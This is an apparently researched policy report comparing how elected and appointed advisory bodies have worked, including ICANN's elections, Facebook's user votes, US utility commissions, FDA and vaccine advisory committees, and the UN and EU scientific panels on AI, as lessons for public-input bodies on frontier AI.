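ICANN's board had written the election bylaws to expire after the 2000 vote, so the elections could end without being abolished. The winners' terms ran out in 2002, and another election would have required a new decision by a board on which the elected directors were a minority. Supporters of direct election had pointed this out before the vote, but won only an extension of the existing directors' terms.

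Opponents mainly argued that the electorate was too small. Greg Crew, an ICANN director who had chaired the committee that designed the election, wrote nine days after the polls closed that having so few active members among so many users could lead to capture by special interests. He asked for a return to an elected council that would choose the directors. The Berkman Center's *ICANN At Large Membership At a Crossroads* quotes his message.

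Crew was right about the risk, since 67 votes had been enough to win Africa's seat. But under his remedy, anyone seeking a seat would have needed only ten votes, a majority of an 18-member council. A council might resist pressure better if its members were well informed and publicly accountable, but thousands of scattered voters are harder to bargain with in private. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study accepted the second argument and concluded that indirect election would increase the danger of capture.

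ICANN's study committee, chaired by the former Swedish prime minister Carl Bildt, proposed in 2001 that only holders of domain names should vote. This would have made voters easier to verify. But VeriSign, which ran the ".com" registry, estimated that commercially oriented organisations made up over 80% of the holders of general-purpose domains such as ".com", and these organisations already had seats on the board. In February 2002, ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, rejected online elections altogether, arguing that the voters were unknown and had selected themselves. He proposed that governments nominate directors to represent the public.

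The board chose neither plan. Under bylaws adopted in 2002, a nominating committee drawn mainly from ICANN's constituent groups selects eight voting directors, and the technical and commercial organisations select six. Users got an advisory committee, which sends delegates to the nominating committee. Since 2010 the organised at-large community has also chosen one of the 16 voting directors. Individual users, who had once elected five directors themselves, now influence the choice through representatives.

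CircleID's *Open Ends Civil Society and Internet Governance Part I* includes critics' argument that ICANN's inner circle applied a double standard when it discredited the election as unrepresentative, because no global election could have met that test. A nominating committee cannot meet it either, but unlike 34,000 people voting separately, it can look for missing skills and regions and check candidates for conflicts of interest. How much this advantage matters depends on whether the board's main weakness is a lack of competence or of independence from its insiders.

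ICANN continued to face doubts about its legitimacy without elections. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, observed in 2009 that ICANN typically responded to such doubts by creating new opportunities for public comment and review. In a 2019 message quoted in a reply by Gaetano (2019), Auerbach still called for a return to the 2000 election system, this time for the entire board. He conceded that there was probably some truth in the claim that large companies had mobilised their employees in Asia-Pacific.

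### Facebook's votes on its rules

Facebook also gave users a vote, but on its rules rather than for members of a body. After a change to its terms of service provoked protests in early 2009, the company promised a vote on any proposed major change that drew more than 7,000 substantive comments. The result would be binding if at least 30% of all active users voted, and advisory otherwise.

None of Facebook's user votes came close to the turnout needed for a binding result. In April 2009, when Facebook had more than 200 million users, about 665,000 people voted. About three-quarters preferred the new terms, and Facebook adopted them. In June 2012, about 340,000 people voted, and a large majority wanted to keep the existing documents, but Facebook adopted the new ones. In November 2012, the company proposed ending the voting system, among other changes. About 88% of the nearly 670,000 people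 who voted that December objected, but a binding result would have needed roughly 300 million votes, and Facebook went ahead.

A percentage threshold becomes harder to reach as a service grows, because every inactive or indifferent user raises the number of votes required. ICANN had instead required only 5,000 registered members worldwide. Neither rule solves the problem of low turnout, because Facebook's allowed the company to disregard everyone who voted and ICANN's allowed a very small group to choose for everyone else. A company planning to let its users elect members of an AI body would have to choose between these risks before it knew how many would vote. Its promise of a vote would mean little if it could also change the threshold afterwards.

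Users could at least read the documents they were voting on. To elect members of a body, they would have had to judge candidates they didn't know, as ICANN's voters did. The Carter Center observed that those voters often relied on nationality to choose.

### Elected utility commissioners

The ICANN election happened once, and there was no similar body with appointed directors to compare it with. American utility regulation offers a better comparison. Every state has a commission that regulates utilities, including the prices many electricity companies charge. The public elects the commissioners in about ten states, and the governor appoints them in most others.

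The economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate proposed a theory of how the two systems differ in *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (2003). People choosing a governor weigh schools, taxes, crime and much else, so electricity regulation rarely decides their vote. A governor can therefore lose few votes by appointing commissioners who favour the utilities, which care intensely about regulation. In a separate election for commissioners, regulation is the main issue, so candidates have reason to side with consumers.

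Besley and Coate used several decades of data on electricity prices in American states to test the theory that separate elections make regulators more favourable to consumers. States with elected commissioners had lower household prices, which fits the theory. Maskin and Tirole cited this finding in support of their own model.

It is harder to show that the elections caused the lower prices. States rarely change how they choose commissioners, so the evidence comes mainly from comparing states. States that elect commissioners are mostly in the South, the Great Plains and the West, and they differ from the Northeast in fuel supply, climate, wages and politics. Researchers can control statistically only for the differences they measure. A state whose voters distrust large companies might elect its commissioners and also keep prices low for reasons unrelated to the elections.

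Lower prices do not necessarily mean better regulation. John Formby and colleagues found in 1995 that utilities in states with elected regulators had lower bond ratings, which suggests that lenders expected those regulators to treat utilities more harshly. If borrowing costs more, a utility may invest less, and consumers who have low bills today may face power cuts later. Voters see their bills every month but cannot easily tell when a utility has not built a power station, so elected commissioners have an incentive to favour benefits that voters can see before the next election, as Maskin and Tirole warned.

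New Mexico may provide a better test. Its voters decided in 2020 to replace an elected utility commission with one appointed by the governor, starting in 2023. Researchers can compare how prices, investment and reliability changed there and in similar states, although with only one state making the switch, any difference could still be a coincidence.

Data centres, many of which serve AI, have made some of these elections unusually prominent. In Georgia in November 2025, two Democrats defeated Republican members of the state's Public Service Commission, each with roughly 60% of the vote or more. They had campaigned on rising electricity bills and who should pay for the power that data centres need. Besley and Coate's theory predicts this kind of result when regulation becomes important to voters, because a separate election lets them punish officials for that issue alone.

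The election result does not show how much data centres mattered, since bills had already risen repeatedly and national politics may also have helped the Democrats. It also did not change policy at once. Republicans kept a majority of the five seats, and in December, before the winners took office, the outgoing commission approved a very large expansion of generating capacity, mostly to supply data centres. An AI body with staggered terms would respond to voters at a similar pace, which might be too slow for decisions about a model that its developer expects to replace within months.

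### Scotland's elected health boards

Scotland piloted elections to its regional health boards, which plan and run the National Health Service locally. Scottish ministers had appointed most of the boards' members. Under a 2009 law, two regions, Fife and Dumfries and Galloway, held postal elections for some of the seats in 2010. People could vote from the age of 16, and they ranked the candidates.

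Enough people were willing to stand, but turnout was about 23% in Dumfries and Galloway and about 14% in Fife. The authorities sent ballot papers to people already on a register, and a far larger share of eligible people took part than in ICANN's or Facebook's votes. But making voting easy does not give people a reason to choose between candidates for a body they rarely think about.

The pilot gave directly elected members and local councillors a combined majority on each board. But ministers still set the budgets and could direct the boards, so an elected member who had promised to save a local service might have had no money to do so. Voters could then have blamed that member for an outcome the member had little control over.

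Scottish ministers decided in 2013 not to extend the health board elections, and low turnout was one of their main reasons. Two other regions, Grampian and Lothian, had tried advertising appointed posts more widely to attract people who would not normally apply. This may produce a more varied board and cost less than elections, but ministers still make the final choice. Canada and New Zealand have also had part-elected health boards.

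Low turnout matters less if the alternative is appointment by a handful of people, and more if voters differ systematically from non-voters or if elected members claim to speak for everyone. With turnout at 14%, a candidate who won half the votes would have the support of 7% of the electorate. Those voters could still refuse to back the member next time, but their support is a weak basis for overruling colleagues in the name of the public.

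### How much applies to an advisory body

ICANN's directors, the utility commissioners and the health boards all made decisions, whereas most public-input bodies on frontier AI would only advise. Some of this evidence applies to advisory bodies better than the rest.

An advisory body elected by users would face much the same practical problems. It would need a list of voters, a safeguard against multiple registrations and a way to get candidates on the ballot. Turnout might be even lower than in these cases, because people have less reason to vote for members who cannot decide anything. It might not be if AI becomes as prominent in voters' minds as electricity bills were in Georgia.

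The finding on electricity prices applies less directly, because commissioners can lower a price by voting for it, whereas an adviser can only recommend a lower one, which a minister can refuse. The size of the effect therefore can't be used to estimate how elections would change advice on AI. The effect may run in the same direction, but voters might not know whether the government had followed the advice, so they would find it harder to reward or punish elected advisers for results. Members might then compete mainly through public statements, where pandering is easiest.

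A company has less reason to spend money capturing an advisory seat than a seat on a board that can block a release, because it gains less from controlling it. But winning the advisory seat may cost little if hardly anyone votes, and a company could value an elected ally who appears to speak for the public. Auerbach's lawsuit suggests that an elected adviser might be most useful for scrutiny, but he won access to ICANN's records because he was a director with a legal right to inspect them. An advisory body's founding rules would need to give its elected members the same right.

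## What has happened where officials appointed experts?

Officials appoint most of the people who advise governments on technical questions, usually for their expertise. The United States has an unusually long public record of how this works. It has roughly a thousand federal advisory committees, most of them subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. Researchers have compared thousands of drug advisers' votes with their financial ties, and courts have ruled on several attempts by new administrations to replace scientific advisers.

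### What the law requires

Congress passed the Act because it was concerned that advisory committees had multiplied and that the public could not see how they worked. BriefGlance's *Court Halts Kennedy's Vaccine Policy, Citing Illegal Appointments* explains that the Act requires open meetings, public records and a charter stating each committee's mission. An agency can still close part of a meeting to protect trade secrets or classified information, and working groups that report to the full committee can usually meet in private. A committee on frontier AI would often handle trade secrets and security risks, so it might do much of its work in private.

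The Act also requires each committee to be "fairly balanced" in its members' points of view and for the work it does. The federal judge Brian Murphy (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, quoted the regulations that explain this phrase. Under these regulations, an agency should consider whom the committee's recommendations could affect, search widely for candidates and, if the work is technical, include people with relevant qualifications. The regulations set no quotas, so officials can disagree in good faith about whether a vaccine committee, for example, needs a balance of medical specialities or of opinions about vaccines.

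Federal ethics rules treat independent experts differently from members who represent an interest. Experts whom an agency appoints for their own judgement usually become "special government employees". They must report their finances, and the law bars them from matters in which they have a financial interest unless the agency grants a waiver. Representatives speak for a stakeholder group and nobody expects them to be impartial, so most of the conflict rules do not apply to them. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, warned that some agencies were calling members representatives but treating their advice as independent, so nobody had screened those members for conflicts.

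Judges disagree about whether they can enforce balance. In 1989 consumer groups challenged a food safety committee that had no consumer advocates, and lost. One of the three appeal judges thought the committee was balanced, another thought courts had no standard for deciding, and the third sided with the consumer groups. In 2008 a federal appeals court in California also found no usable standard in a case about trade advisers. The federal appeals court in Boston disagreed in 2020, although it accepted that an agency can balance a committee in many ways. Balance is easiest to enforce when an obvious group is missing. Also in 2020, a judge in Washington ruled against a national commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement.

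### Financial ties and votes on drugs

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve particular drugs. It usually follows their advice but does not have to. Members vote individually and disclose their financial ties, so researchers can compare members' votes with their ties.

Peter Lurie and four colleagues published one such comparison in the medical journal JAMA in 2006. They studied the agendas and transcripts of all 221 FDA drug committee meetings held from 2001 to 2004, which involved 16 committees. The FDA had tightened its disclosure rules for meetings about specific products in January 2002. In an earlier survey of committee members, more than three-quarters approved of disclosing more than the FDA then did in each of six financial categories, according to the study, Public Citizen's *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*.

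At least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict in 73% of the meetings. Counting each person once per meeting attended, 28% of members and voting consultants disclosed one. Almost a fifth of the consulting arrangements were worth more than $10,000, and 30% of the investments were worth more than $25,000. Only 1% of committee members stood aside.

The link between these ties and members' votes was weak. Members with any conflict were about 10% more likely to vote for the drug under review. Oddly, the link was statistically significant for ties to competitors and for all ties combined, but not for ties to the drug's own maker. When Lurie and colleagues recalculated the votes without members who had conflicts, they found that most drugs would have had less favourable margins, but the majority would not have changed at any meeting.

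People drew opposite conclusions from the study. Managed Healthcare Executive (2006) quoted Lurie and colleagues' view that such bias "would never be tolerated in a jury". The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reported that the FDA's supporters took the study as proof that the disclosure rules were working. The study is weak evidence for that because it covered little of the period before the new rules. The recalculation also doesn't account for persuasion. If a member with a conflict persuades three colleagues, removing that member's vote still leaves the colleagues' three votes in the count.

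In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter used a much larger sample: 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She also separated members with ties only to the company whose drug was under review from those who also had ties to its competitors. She reported her results as odds ratios, which the last column below converts into probabilities by assuming a member with no ties votes for the company half the time.

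| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio for a vote in the company's favour | Example probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Company and competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 54% |
| Company only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Served on advisory boards for that company only | 4.97 | 83% |

A member who consults for several rivals has less to gain from favouring one of them, much as opposing biases can partly offset each other in Krishna and Morgan's model of expert advice. Another explanation is that companies recruit people who already believe in their products. A cardiologist may get a seat on a drugmaker's advisory board because of existing enthusiasm for its new type of drug, and would have voted for the drug anyway. Voting records can't separate these explanations.

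The estimates are also imprecise. Judging by the p-values, the true figure for advisory boards could plausibly be between about 1.6 and 15, and the gap between 1.49 and 1.16 could be due to chance. The evidence that a tie to one company biases votes is therefore stronger than the evidence that ties to several companies do not.

Even so, the results suggest that a ban on every financial tie would be too broad, because it would exclude many experienced people whose votes show no clear bias. The problem would be harder for a body on frontier AI, because only a few companies build the most capable systems, and many of the people who understand these systems best hold shares in just one of those companies.

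Members who speak for the public can have such ties too. FDA committees include a patient representative and a consumer representative, and drug companies fund some of the organisations these members come from. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has paid less attention to these ties than to its scientists' ties.

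### The bar on grant holders

An official who decides what counts as a conflict of interest can use that power to change who sits on a committee. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred people who held the agency's research grants from its advisory committees. He argued that advisers funded by the agency could not be independent of it.

This worry was reasonable, since a scientist hoping for another grant may hesitate to criticise the funder. But the bar did not apply to scientists funded by companies the EPA regulates. Critics also replied that researchers compete for the grants on scientific merit, and that the bar would exclude many of the academics who knew most about pollution.

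Three federal courts ruled against the EPA in 2020 over its bar on grant holders serving on its committees. A judge in New York found that the agency had not given adequate reasons for the bar and later struck it down. The appeals court in Boston revived a lawsuit by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and held that judges can review a committee's balance and inappropriate influence on it. The appeals court in Washington found that the EPA had not properly explained why it departed from federal ethics rules that let grant holders serve. The EPA then dropped the bar, which had lasted about two and a half years. The courts mainly faulted the agency's reasoning, so a better-explained bar might have survived.

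Meanwhile, the EPA had replaced many of its advisers. Its seven-member Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee is a rare case in which different appointees' answers to the same question can be compared. In 2018 the agency disbanded a panel of specialists who had been helping the committee review the limit on fine particles in the air, then an annual average of 12 micrograms per cubic metre. In 2019, after heavy turnover, the committee could not agree that the limit needed tightening. The disbanded specialists met on their own that year and recommended a limit between 8 and 10.

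A later administration appointed a new committee, which agreed in 2022 that the limit was too weak. Most of its members also favoured 8 to 10, and the EPA chose 9 in 2024. The new committee had more recent studies to consider, so the advice did not change only because the members did. But the specialists and the previous committee had reviewed much the same evidence in 2019, so the choice of members probably affected the advice.

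### Dismissing a whole committee

The new air committee existed because Michael Regan, who ran the EPA under President Biden, had dismissed every member of the old one in March 2021, along with the agency's broader Science Advisory Board. He said this would repair the damage done by the grant bar and other departures from normal practice. Critics called the dismissals a purge. Some of the dismissed advisers sued, arguing that the new committees were unbalanced, but a federal court rejected their claims, according to Malone and Malone's *ACIP Goes Back to Court*.

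In January 2025, days after President Trump returned to office, the EPA dismissed the members of both committees again, saying that the Biden administration had politicised them. Regan had a better reason for his dismissals than a change of party, because courts had rejected a rule that had shaped the committees he inherited. But he also gave later officials a precedent, which Malone and Malone use to defend the replacement of the federal vaccine committee in 2025. Robert Malone was one of the replacements, so he has a personal stake.

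One restriction survived these changes. The Clean Air Act requires the air committee to include a member of the National Academy of Sciences, a physician and a representative of state air pollution agencies, and the head of the EPA cannot change that. The requirement still leaves at least four of the seven seats open.

### Replacing the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines since 1964. Once the CDC adopts the committee's recommendations, most private insurers must cover the recommended vaccines at no cost to patients.

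Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the committee on 9 June 2025. He cited their financial ties to drug companies, according to *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* in The Defender, which is published by an advocacy group that Kennedy used to lead. He also said that the administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority until 2028. The lawyer Aaron Siri, in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit*, defends the removals by arguing that the old members promoted vaccines with little regard for safety.

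Critics replied that the committee already required members to disclose conflicts of interest and to abstain when they had one. Kanter and colleagues reported in JAMA in August 2025 that conflicts had been common among members in 2000 but had since become rare. Any serious conflicts would have been a reason to remove the members who had them, not all 17.

Kennedy announced the first replacements two days later and added others over the following months. The old selection process took about two years, according to Murphy. Staff invited nominations from 30 medical and professional organisations, among others. Applicants submitted letters of recommendation and conflict-of-interest forms, and a steering committee reviewed them. Murphy estimated that the new process took less than four months, even on the most generous count.

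The new members included a psychiatrist, a transplant surgeon, a paediatric cardiologist and a professor of operations management. Murphy accepted that many were experts in their own fields, but found that only six of the committee's 15 members in early 2026 seemed to have meaningful experience with vaccines, even giving the two newest members the benefit of the doubt.

The government quickly moved several vaccines from a routine recommendation to "shared clinical decision-making", in which the patient and doctor decide together whether to vaccinate.

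| Date | Who acted | Change | After the ruling of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Kennedy, before the dismissals | Told the CDC to stop recommending the Covid vaccine for pregnant women and healthy children | Not suspended |
| June 2025 | New committee | Recommended flu vaccines without the preservative thimerosal | Suspended |
| September 2025 | New committee | Ended the routine recommendation of the Covid vaccine | Suspended |
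| December 2025 | New committee, by 8 votes to 3 | Left hepatitis B vaccination to individual choice for babies whose mothers test negative | Suspended |
| January 2026 | Head of the CDC, without a committee vote | Cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11 | Suspended |

Kennedy and the CDC made the first and last of these changes without consulting either the old committee or the new one. So protecting advisers from dismissal would not have been enough to ensure that officials sought their advice.

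### What the courts decided

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Murphy suspended the appointments of 13 members, all of the new committee's votes, and the January changes to the childhood schedule. He found that the groups would probably succeed in showing that the committee was unbalanced, because people without relevant expertise do not represent the range of views among those who have it. The department had also given no reason for ignoring its own selection rules.

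The ruling was preliminary and based on limited evidence. The government had offered little more than the short biographies on the committee's website, and Siri complains that it could easily have filed full accounts of the members' experience. Murphy did not decide whether Kennedy had unduly influenced the committee. He also declined to ban the committee from meeting or to decide which members should stay, because choosing a balance was the department's job.

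The government appealed on 29 April, but only against the suspension of the 13 members, so even if it wins, the committee's votes and the January changes will stay suspended while the case continues. In June the government asked the court to speed up the appeal. The medical groups replied that the department had stalled the process for months, according to Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*.

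At the hearing in Boston on 6 October, the chief judge, David Barron, said that Murphy's order did not explain his legal authority to block the appointees, according to the Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). *The ACIP Case Gets Stranger*, by Malone and Malone, describes two of the judges' main difficulties. The law that Murphy relied on lets a court postpone a government action, but these appointments had already taken effect. Another judge, William Kayatta, asked whether the medical groups would still have been harmed if the new committee had adopted the exact advice they wanted. Their lawyer said yes, because the committee would still be unbalanced.

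If an unbalanced advisory body causes harm only when its advice is bad, people may have to wait for bad advice before they can sue. Treating the imbalance itself as the harm lets them sue sooner, but courts may then have to review many appointments that never affect anyone.

By mid-November 2026 the appeal was still pending. The committee had cancelled three meetings and scheduled the next for February 2027, according to Jaxen's *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*. The two sides blame each other for the delay. The government's lawyer told the appeals court that any new appointees would also end up in court. Experts cited in UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked* said nothing had stopped Kennedy from appointing members through the proper procedure. On 30 October, the CDC published a call for nominations.

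IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* describes a 63-year-old man who paid $40 for a newly approved flu vaccine because his insurer would not cover it without the committee's recommendation. If the committee recommends the vaccine as late as January 2027, many insurers may not have to cover it until January 2029.

States and medical societies have begun to use other vaccine schedules. Some states wrote earlier schedules into their own rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *RFK Jr.’s Changes to Vaccine Schedule, Advisers Paused by Judge*. According to YubaNet, the American Academy of Pediatrics publishes a rival schedule that more than 12 national medical societies have endorsed. Doctors can therefore still find expert advice, but the official committee has lost the authority it had when most of them followed it.

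### Which safeguards held

Fixed terms did not protect the vaccine committee's members. They served staggered terms of up to four years, which would have kept the old majority in place for most of Kennedy's time in office if he had let the terms run. But a term only sets the latest date a member leaves. To slow down an official who wants a different committee, the rules must also forbid early removal except for a stated cause, such as misconduct or an undisclosed conflict of interest.

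Protection from removal may be harder to give to members of a body with real power. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld appointments to a preventive care task force, whose recommendations also trigger insurance coverage, partly because the health secretary could remove its members at will. The government's *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026) describes a dispute over whether that ruling took the vaccine committee outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The medical groups argued that it did not, because the committee's advice has no effect until the head of the CDC adopts it. Protected terms would probably be easier to give to members of a purely advisory AI body than to members of one whose recommendations automatically bind companies.

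Outside nomination worked for decades but depended on the health secretary's cooperation. The process was set out mainly in the department's own documents, and Kennedy appointed members without following it. Murphy could use those documents as evidence of how far the department had strayed from its normal practice, but officials can rewrite them. In December 2025, the government dropped its general requirement for plans to balance committee membership. CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access* reported critics' warnings that a new charter for the vaccine committee could help Kennedy restrict access to vaccines further.

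A stronger version, which none of these cases tested, would set the process in statute and require the official to choose from an outside body's list. The nominating bodies could have their own conflicts of interest. For example, the American Academy of Pediatrics receives funding from several vaccine manufacturers, according to The Defender's *Lawyers for RFK Jr. Ask Court to Allow CDC Vaccine Advisers*.

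Because FDA advisers disclosed their ties, researchers could measure how those ties related to votes. But disclosure rarely kept advisers from voting, and it doesn't protect them from removal, since an official can cite the disclosed ties as grounds for dismissal. Disclosure would be more useful if a rule set in advance which ties exclude a member from which decisions.

Judicial review was the only safeguard that reversed any of these actions, but it was slow and incomplete. The courts took more than two years to end the grant bar. Murphy's ruling came nine months after the vaccine committee's dismissal, and by then the government had put all three contested votes into effect. The ruling did not reinstate the 17 dismissed members, so the country had no working committee. The medical groups could sue only because the Federal Advisory Committee Act covers committees that advise the federal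 government. If an AI company dismissed its own advisers, outsiders would have no similar claim unless the company had made a legally binding commitment to keep them.

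## How are today's AI advisory bodies appointed?

Officials chose the members of nearly all the bodies that now advise governments on AI, and most of those members are experts. The United Nations, the European Union and Canada each appointed new bodies in 2026, and the United States appointed the members of its first national AI committee in 2022. Meta's Oversight Board is a useful comparison because a company created it.

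| Body | Who nominates | Who appoints | Size and term | Quotas | Conflict rules | Seats for the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel | Applicants and states | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | 40; three years | At most two per nationality or affiliation | Members disclose interests | None |
| EU Scientific Panel | Applicants | European Commission | Up to 60; two years, renewable | One to three per country; four-fifths from the EU and its close partners | No jobs with AI providers; public declarations | None |
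| EU Advisory Forum | Applicants | European Commission | 174; two years, renewable once | No fixed numbers | Interested parties can sit | None for individuals; civil society groups sit |
| Canada's National Council on AI | Not stated | Prime Minister | 13; term not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| US National AI Advisory Committee | The public | Commerce Department | 27 at first; three years | No fixed numbers | Federal ethics rules | None |
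| Meta's Oversight Board | The board, Meta and the public | Trustees | Up to 40; three years, renewable twice | Regional spread, no fixed numbers | Code of conduct | None |

No member of these bodies is elected by the public or drawn by lot, so the public can at most suggest names. The bodies differ much more in how they treat nationality and ties to AI companies.

### Forty names for forty seats at the UN

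The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel summarises existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in a yearly report, and does not prescribe policy. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) required the Secretary-General to hold an open call, consider nominations from member states and recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees could not serve.

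More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the United Nations' AI panel between 25 September and 31 October 2025, according to the UN's *FAQ*. About one applicant in 65 got a seat. Guterres said in the UN's *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* that the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's digital office and UNESCO had reviewed the candidates.

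He then sent the Assembly 40 names for 40 seats. States could accept or reject the list but could not choose between candidates, so UN officials did most of the choosing. The same three bodies also provide staff for the panel's secretariat. According to the UN, the secretariat doesn't direct the panel's scientific work, and the UN doesn't review or approve the panel's findings.

In February 2026, the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United States called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Inquirer Plus reported that the US delegate also complained about "the nontransparent way" the panel was chosen. The criteria were public, but a criterion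 such as "outstanding expertise" leaves officials wide discretion when thousands of people apply.

Ukraine objected to one member, the expert nominated by Russia, because of his links to Russian institutions and a state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the whole list at once, so Ukraine could not oppose him without withholding its support from the other 39. Separate votes would have solved that problem but would also have let a majority of states exclude scientists from unpopular countries.

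### What the UN's limits measure

States had argued for months over the limits on membership. A June draft (United Nations, 2025) limited how many members could share a nationality and gave weight to states' nominations. A July draft (United Nations, 2025) instead limited how many could share an affiliation and dropped the reference to nominations. The final text included both limits and restored the reference to nominations.

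Oweke, who previously negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the disagreement behind these changes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides had a reasonable concern. Governments are more likely to use a report if they helped choose its authors, but a scientist nominated by a government may hesitate to embarrass it.

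The cap on nationality spreads influence less widely than it seems. According to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, the members from Senegal, Iran, Latvia, and Saint Kitts and Nevis all work at American universities. Only two members count as American, but these four probably share many colleagues, funders and sources with those two. Two of the four work at Princeton, the most that the cap on affiliation allows. All four may still understand their home countries' needs better than an American colleague would, so the cap has some value, but it doesn't guarantee the independent judgements that Condorcet's theorem requires.

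The UN rules also allow AI company employees to serve. Four of the 40 members, as Oweke points out, work mainly for large American technology companies (Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce). Members must disclose their interests when they apply and keep the information up to date, but the resolution doesn't specify which interests disqualify someone.

### Doubts about the UN panel's independence

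The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report contained no declarations of individual members' interests. The report named the panel's funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much they gave or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues said these omissions were not evidence of capture, but they wanted itemised declarations and a standing committee that could tell members to step aside. Dignum had served on the earlier UN body that recommended creating the panel, so she was not hostile to the idea.

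In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. A tie to a donor is less direct than a salary from an AI company and does not show that anyone changed a finding. But published declarations would have let readers judge the ties before a newspaper reported them.

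Company executives have a separate UN-linked body. The ITU, which helped review the panel's candidates, convened the AI for Good Global Commission, which was due to meet for the first time in July 2026. Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission* lists among its members the heads of Amazon and Nvidia, the president of Microsoft and a co-founder of Anthropic. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, co-chairs it with Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame. Keeping executives on a separate body could make the scientific panel more independent, but Salesforce's chief scientist sits on that panel.

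Critics have also argued that the members shaped the panel's first report. Tucker and colleagues found that it emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and gave much less space to the harms and inequalities that existing AI systems produce. They noted that these priorities resemble the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* argues that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist whom the members elected as one of two co-chairs, influenced the report's definition of AI through his concern with existential risk. It also argues that this definition draws attention away from the people who build and use AI.

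This is weak evidence that composition changed the advice. A panel with different members might have set the same priorities if they thought the evidence on catastrophic risk was growing fastest. The report says no member endorses every point, but it presents a broad consensus and doesn't identify who disagreed about what. If the panel published minority views alongside members' interests, researchers could at least check whether the two were related, as they did with the FDA's drug advisers.

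Replacing the four members from technology companies with independent members would not remove every source of bias, because the evidence would stay the same. Tucker and colleagues point out that the report warns about companies testing their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from those companies and people close to them.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a short record. It published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, according to its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Its *Preliminary Report* page schedules the next annual report for a meeting in May 2027. The first members' terms run until February 2029, so nobody can yet compare their work with that of a different set of members. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference at a review in 2027, which gives members less security than their three-year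 terms suggest.

### National quotas and industry ties in the EU

The European Union has separate advisory bodies for independent experts and interested parties. Its Scientific Panel of independent experts advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models. Its Advisory Forum of interested parties gives broader advice on carrying out the Act. The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) invited applications to the panel in June 2025, and its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the members of both bodies almost a year later.

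*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025) sets rules for the panel that are much more detailed than the UN's. The Commission must appoint between one and three experts from each of the EU's 27 member states and the three other countries in the European Economic Area (Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). It can leave a country out if nobody suitable applies or if including someone would leave a gap in the panel's expertise. At least four-fifths of the experts must come from these 30 countries. When two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one whose gender is underrepresented.

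Zenner (2025), an aide to a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, criticised the national quotas in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* before the Commission chose the members. He wrote that governments had pressured the Commission into accepting quotas by using their power to approve the rules. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would each have an expert on the most advanced AI. He wanted specialists who test AI models outside the companies, and more members in their twenties and thirties, because earlier European expert groups had relied too heavily on generalists.

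The final list allows a rough check of his concern. By nationality, 49 of the 60 members on the European Commission page come from the 30 countries, one more than the minimum. The Commission could therefore have given one more seat to someone from elsewhere without breaking the four-fifths rule. The limit of three members per country may have mattered more, because Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden all reached it and so could not have had a fourth, however good the candidate.

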